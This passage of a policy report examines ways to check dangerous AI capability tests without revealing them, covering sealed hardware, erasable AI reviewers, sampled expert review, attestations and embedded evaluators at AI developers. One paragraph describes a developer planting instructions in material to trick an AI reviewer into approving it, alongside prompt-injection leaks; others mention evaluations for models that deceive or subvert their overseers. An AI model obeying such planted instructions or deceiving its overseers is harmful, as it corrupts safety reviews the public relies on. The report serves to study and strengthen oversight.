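In a hazard review, the machine should erase the material whatever the outcome and release only a short verdict. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) suggests restricting a model to a few approved outputs, such as "first" or "second", and giving it no memory between uses. For the puzzle box, the reviewer could label each of the 100 short answers correct, wrong, ambiguous or unsure. Four possible labels take two bits per answer, so the review would release 200 bits, compared with about 5,000 in the answers themselves.

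A short verdict is safe only if both sides agree in advance what it can mean. An outsider who could choose the reviewer's questions might ask, "Does the answer involve tilting?" and learn the secret from a one-bit answer. Filtering longer replies is riskier. Duddu and He built a proof of concept that trains a model not to repeat sensitive phrases and rewords any reply that still reveals them. They report almost no leakage in their tests. This approach works for private details such as names, but somebody could open the seventh panel as easily from a paraphrase of the marking guide as from the original.

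Stephenson and colleagues also considered what happens if the hardware's providers are dishonest. They divide the secret among several providers so that *k* of them must collude to read it. Let *p* be the chance of catching each colluder and *C* the penalty if any of them is caught. Collusion does not pay as long as the secret's value to the colluders is at most

*k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

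With a 10% chance of detection and a $10 million penalty, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $1.1 million. If three providers would have to collude to steal it, the limit rises to about $11 million. This is a sensible way to protect an invention, whose value to a thief is roughly what it would sell for. The calculation is much less informative about hazardous content, because the public could lose far more than a thief would gain, and a fine would not deter a hostile government.

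The reviewer's own judgement is harder to guarantee. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested whether ten models, acting for an inventor, would share more when they had evidence of a secure environment. They scored how much each model revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the model believed it had no protection and 0.45 when the prompt claimed, without evidence, that sealed hardware was in use. A successful security check raised the average only to 0.47, and three models revealed less after the check than before. A failed check cut the average to 0.09. The models responded much more reliably to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety. The experiment used ordinary computers and simulated checks. A developer can avoid the problem by having the program load the files, so that no model has to decide whether to share them.

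A developer could also plant instructions in the material for the reviewer to approve it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites work in which a crafted email or web page could trick an AI assistant into leaking information. A similar trick might produce a favourable verdict, and no outsider could find it by reading the session afterwards, because the session would be gone. The outsider can at least test the reviewer beforehand, measuring how well it handles a harmless answer key with, say, 20 planted mistakes and some planted instructions.

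The reviewer model could still perform worse on the real key. If it can confirm a hazardous answer, it may almost be able to supply it, in which case the answer adds little to what such models already offer. The answers most worth protecting are those that models can't supply, and for these the reviewer may be able to check only whether the guide is consistent. Developers also train their public models to refuse dangerous subjects, so the reviewer might have to be a version without those safeguards, which would itself need guarding.

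### What each method relies on

| Method | What outsiders must trust | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Model sent to the question-holder | The holder, to run the test honestly and not copy the model | Ordinary practice for open-weight models |
| Hashed answers | The experts' answers, attackers' inability to guess them, and the developer's report of its score | A published protocol with suggested settings |
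| Sealed hardware | The chip's manufacturer, the software, and usually the cloud operator | A prototype with public tests, and a pilot with a secret model and secret prompts |
| Erasable AI reviewer | Everything in the row above, plus the reviewer's competence and resistance to manipulation | Economic theory, simulations, and a proof of concept on harmless documents |

For the puzzle-box package, sealed hardware best suits the four-option questions, because a program can mark them without help. It could also run the short-answer test with a marking model, although that model might misjudge an unexpected method, as the original graders may have. An AI reviewer is worth trying as an extra check on the answer key, but developers should not yet rely on one alone to declare a dangerous test sound.

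### Mistakes that nobody outside can see

All these methods make it harder to discover that the test is bad. Suppose 10 of the 100 short answers in the key are wrong, and the developer tightens its safeguards if a model scores 75 or more. A model that can correctly answer 80% of the questions would score about 72, because its correct answers would be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong, and the developer would not tighten its safeguards. A certificate from sealed hardware would confirm that the score was 72, and might make people trust the score more.

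When a test is public, other people find such mistakes. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google produced a corrected version of SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. Because they could read the test, they were able to fix its wrong labels, repeated questions and excess of questions on some topics.

Bricman's second round, in which experts answer one another's questions, would catch many wrong answers before publication, but it would miss errors that the experts share and throw out good questions whose answers can be worded in several ways. An ambiguous question can also get through if the experts all read it the same way. For example, the answer to "Which way should the box tilt?" depends on whether the box is viewed from the front or the back. If the experts all assumed the front, a model that answered for the back would get no marks for a correct answer.

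A test of the wrong skill is even harder to detect. The questions might ask for the name of the joint behind the seventh panel, when beginners get stuck because they don't know to tilt the box. A model could fail every question and still help them open it. Outsiders would see a low score and conclude that the model was safe. The model's developer is in no better position to object if, as in the 2026 pilot, it can't see the questions or its model's replies.

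Remote execution allows some checks on a test that nobody reads. The holder can give a model only the four answer options for each of the 200 questions. Guessing would get about 50 right and rarely more than 62, so a score of 90 would show that the options alone reveal some of the answers. The holder can also run several strong models from different developers and count the questions on which they all agree on an answer that differs from the key. The key may be wrong on those questions, or the models may share an error. If there are 17 such questions, a person can settle the matter by reading those instead of all 200. Someone would still have to compare the questions with what stops real beginners to find out whether the test measures the right skill.

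## Letting a few readers report to everyone else

A computer can run the developer's test and publish a total, but a person still has to compare the questions with the points where real beginners get stuck. The developer could let a few readers do this and publish an attestation, a signed statement of what they checked and what they found. Everyone else would read the attestation instead of the material. This can inform any number of people without teaching them the hazardous knowledge, as long as they have good reason to believe the readers.

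### Reruns in economics

Economics journals already use a simple version of this. When the economist from the Secure Research Service submits her paper on school results and earnings, she cannot send the journal the records. The American Economic Association's journals ask authors for the code behind their results. If the data is confidential, someone who already has access can run the code on the real records and tell the journal whether the numbers match, so no record has to leave the enclave.

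A reader could do the same for the puzzle box by running the developer's scoring program on the original transcripts. This would expose an invented or miscopied score but not a bad test, because an answer key with ten mistakes produces the same misleading score every time. Any competent person with access could do the rerun, since it takes little judgement. Assessing the marking guide requires someone who understands puzzle boxes, and the public has to trust that person's opinion as well as their honesty.

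### What STREAM asks developers to do

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, formally provides for attestations in reports on chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria, which its designers revised after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing points if it confirms in the report that it gave them to an independent party, which then attests to them.

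McCaslin and colleagues want developers to describe their elicitation methods in detail. They recommend that a third party attest to the rigour of the work when only the sensitive details would prove that the testers tried hard. The puzzle-box developer, for example, could publish "one day of extra training", and a reader who had seen the page about repair manuals could add that she knew of no better method.

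STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, regardless of the test's quality. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet the standard even if the evaluation is badly flawed, as long as outsiders have the information they need to discover the flaws. But when some of that information goes only to a third-party attester, only she can discover the flaws it reveals, so she has to judge the test herself.

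### What readers should put in an attestation

The public needs to know what the readers saw, what the developer withheld, what the readers checked and what would have changed their verdict. The table gives examples for the puzzle box.

| Subject | Empty statement | Useful statement |
|---|---|---|
| What they saw | "We had access to the relevant material." | "We read the whole elicitation method and 30 of the 300 questions, which we drew by lot." |
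| What the developer withheld | "Some details are confidential." | "The developer did not show us its training costs. This did not affect our verdict." |
| What they checked | "The test is robust." | "We answered the 30 questions ourselves before opening the key, and disagreed with it on one." |
| What would have changed the verdict | Nothing | "We would have rejected the test if more than two of the 30 questions had been faulty." |

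A good example to follow is the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It reviews a report in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that lead to a catastrophe. METR listed the evidence it received: the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, samples of test data, and written and spoken answers from staff.

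Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much they covered, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether Anthropic had weighed those reasons fairly against the public's interest in knowing, and whether any redactions were relevant to METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. On METR's advice, Anthropic added to the public version that it had shared an estimate of the increase, along with some details of the difference.

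METR labelled each of its criticisms minor, significant or critical, with "critical" meaning likely to overturn the main conclusion. The published review has nine minor criticisms, three significant and no critical, so the public can see roughly how secure the main conclusion was. An earlier draft had 17 minor and six significant criticisms. Anthropic fixed some of the problems between the two versions, a benefit of review that outsiders rarely see.

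One of METR's complaints was that Anthropic had not spelled out which evidence would have changed its conclusion if it had come out differently. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to go further and register such conditions with a third party before testing. In their hypothetical example, a developer tells the British and American government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met, one of which is that the model improves novices' success rate by 30 percentage points or more.

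Attesters should set their own conditions before they open the package, or they may decide that whatever number of mistakes they found is tolerable. They should also state the conditions as numbers where they can, because a condition like "we would have rejected the test if no question had mentioned tilting" reveals the answer.

### Reading a tenth of the questions

Readers can catch widespread faults without seeing most of the material. The puzzle-box package contains 300 questions, including both four-option and short-answer ones. Suppose that 30 of them are faulty, with a wrong answer in the key or wording that allows two answers, and that a reader draws 30 at random. The chance that the first is sound is 270/300. If it is, the chance that the second is sound is 269/299, and so on. Multiplying all 30 fractions gives about 0.036, the chance that she draws no faulty questions. By reading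 a tenth of the test, she therefore has about a 96% chance of drawing at least one.

| Faulty questions among the 300 | Chance that a random 30 include none |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% |
| 30 | 4% |
| 15 | 20% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 1 | 90% |

If she finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 28 of the 300 questions are faulty. She should attest to that limit rather than to the absence of errors. If three questions were faulty, she would need to read about 190 of the 300 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

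These figures assume that she recognises every fault she sees. If she notices only seven in ten, the chance that she reports none when there are 30 faults rises from 4% to about 10%. The developer also has to commit to the list of questions before anyone draws from it, for instance by publishing a hash of the file. Otherwise it could correct the 30 chosen questions just before she reads them.

How she draws the sample matters too. Suppose all the four-option questions are sound but ten of the 100 short answers are wrong. A random sample of 30 questions from the whole test would miss all ten mistakes 34% of the time. If she draws all 30 from the short-answer questions, the chance falls to 2%, but she learns 30 of the most dangerous answers instead of about ten.

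The same approach works for checking graders. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, three experts regrade a random 192 of 1,920 model responses to see how well an automatic grader did. Their grades correlate with the automatic grader's at about 0.8, and they find no egregious errors.

Sampling is bad at finding problems that involve more than one question. If 20 questions are near copies of 20 others, a random sample of 30 will include both halves of any given pair only 1% of the time, and the reader has less than a one-in-five chance of seeing at least one complete pair. Software can search for copies without anyone else having to read the questions. Sampling will also usually miss the one successful conversation among 5,000 transcripts, and it doesn't help with a one-page elicitation method, which somebody has to read in full.

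Readers can't tell from a sample of questions what the test leaves out. If nobody wrote a question about tilting, all 300 questions could be sound and the test would still miss the point where beginners get stuck. At least one reader therefore needs to see the threat model, which describes how beginners fail, and compare it with an index of the whole test.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

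Two developers have recently let outside evaluators work on their premises and report publicly. The published arrangements show what developers will agree to, though they mostly concern whether models misbehave or speed up AI research, and only partly resemble a review of weapons-related questions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions, which is the basic idea of an attestation. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*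 (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions.

Earlier terms were stricter. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that predated the October announcement. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions.

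OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the people controlling them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

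| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Jurkovic and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR at Anthropic under the October terms | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
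| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of Apollo's terms. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule makes OpenAI answerable for what its staff tell an evaluator, but also lets it keep an awkward remark out of the report. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

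Transluce will likewise publish which of its access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. The ban on results about internal-only models is harder to make up for. A developer may keep its most capable models internal for months, during which the public would learn nothing about them from Transluce. Only the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

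OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz agrees, though he considers all four organisations good choices. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Dependence on the developer

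An evaluator who offends a developer may not be invited back. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. Donations fund its work, and METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in six months. Developers therefore have little financial leverage over METR, but it still needs their permission to do this work.

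METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its private information. METR says it pushed back only on redactions it considered important enough, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships, but stands by its conclusions.

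Silent withdrawal is the most damaging of these terms because it distorts the whole set of published reviews. Suppose ten developers each invite a reviewer, and two withdraw when they learn that the verdict will be bad. The public sees only the eight favourable reviews. In METR's pilot, four companies stayed to the end, but outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth started and left. An easy remedy is for the evaluator to announce each review when it begins, give a date for the result, and report any withdrawal.

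There is also evidence that giving a reviewer access does not guarantee a favourable review. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's criticisms included the size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access. That is encouraging, but METR has not yet published a verdict that would stop a profitable release. In both the 2025 sabotage review and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low.

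Developers also have a say in who evaluates them. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate concerns, but for a test as dangerous as the puzzle box, an outside party should do the screening.

### Redactions that also protect the business

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest test so far of reporting under redaction. It examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed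 about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep rival developers from using confidential details to move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

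This is much better than a bare verdict, but the redactions removed what a sceptic would most want to examine. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Someone who thinks the true figure is near the bottom of that range cannot see the evidence that persuaded METR otherwise.

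The redactions left at least one unwelcome opinion public. In its companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR wrote that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A developer that could veto conclusions might have cut that sentence.

Anthropic's reason is partly commercial, since a rival would benefit from the information. Safety may also be a reason, because people who think AI is advancing too fast would not want every developer to learn how to go faster. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. A developer could make this easier to judge by labelling every redaction "hazard", "business" or both. The attester would then check the labels and publish the number of each.

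The labels should also determine who sees the redacted text. A developer can reasonably show a trade secret to 20 reviewers under a contract, because a leak would mainly cost its owner money. Far fewer people should see a marking guide, since leaking it could harm people who never agreed to the risk. If a developer limits both to the same small group, the public loses the scrutiny that more reviewers could safely have given the trade secret.

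Evaluators also need somewhere to appeal redactions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee. That committee is independent of the managers, but it is still part of the organisation under review. A government institute would be a better judge of whether a sentence about the puzzle box is dangerous or merely embarrassing.

### Too few qualified readers

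Only a few organisations have the expertise to do this work, and one of them, METR, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR has a blind spot, its attestations for the two companies may contain the same mistake, and the public may take them as independent confirmation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* says that evaluators who serve several companies could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another. It also reports that Apollo and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so even qualified readers may lack the time to find much.

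A small group that holds many companies' secrets is also an attractive target. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and, at the most restricted level, lets only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with. METR still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one, and systematically probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either case.

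Dividing the work under a need-to-know rule also makes more people eligible to review, since someone can judge a question about sliding panels without knowing how to evaluate an AI model. Sampling reduces the time each expert has to give. At 20 minutes a question, reading all 300 questions would take 100 hours, but a sample of 30 takes ten hours, which a university researcher can fit into two days. AI reviewers that retain nothing they read could examine the other 270 and pick out a few for the researcher to check.

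Giving evaluators more access will not make up for a lack of skill. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important as well as access. Developers and governments that want attestations in five years will have to train people now, and most of the training can use enclaves that hold harmless data.

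### Critics who cannot repeat the check

An economist who distrusts a rerun can apply for accreditation and repeat the analysis herself, but someone who doubts METR can't do the same with what Anthropic redacted. If every doubter could check the hazardous content, the developer would again have the forty readers it was trying to avoid. Critics therefore have to trust the people who make the attestation, even though they may have good reason to disagree with them.

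One answer is to let the critics choose an additional reader. If each reader has an illustrative 0.1% chance of leaking per year, adding a sixth person to a group of five raises the chance of a leak over ten years from about 5% to 6%. That small increase is worth accepting if the sixth reader starts out believing that the test is worthless. She would need the same vetting and secrecy duties as the others, and the right to publish a dissent. McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to describe notable disagreements about their results, but a signed dissent would be harder to soften than a developer's summary.

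Critics can also repeat the parts of an evaluation that are safe to share. Suppose the readers attest that the testers got the most out of the model, and the developer has published its transcripts from the harmless box. A critic with access to the same model can spend a week trying to improve its score on the harmless box. If she raises the score from 40% to 70%, she has strong evidence that the testers did not try hard enough, even though she has never seen the hazardous questions.

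Critics may have to wait to see everything else. The readers can deposit their notes and the questions they sampled with an outside body, which releases them once the content is no longer dangerous. Critics could then check whether the readers missed an obvious mistake. This check would come too late to affect the decision about the model, but readers who expect it have a reason to work carefully.
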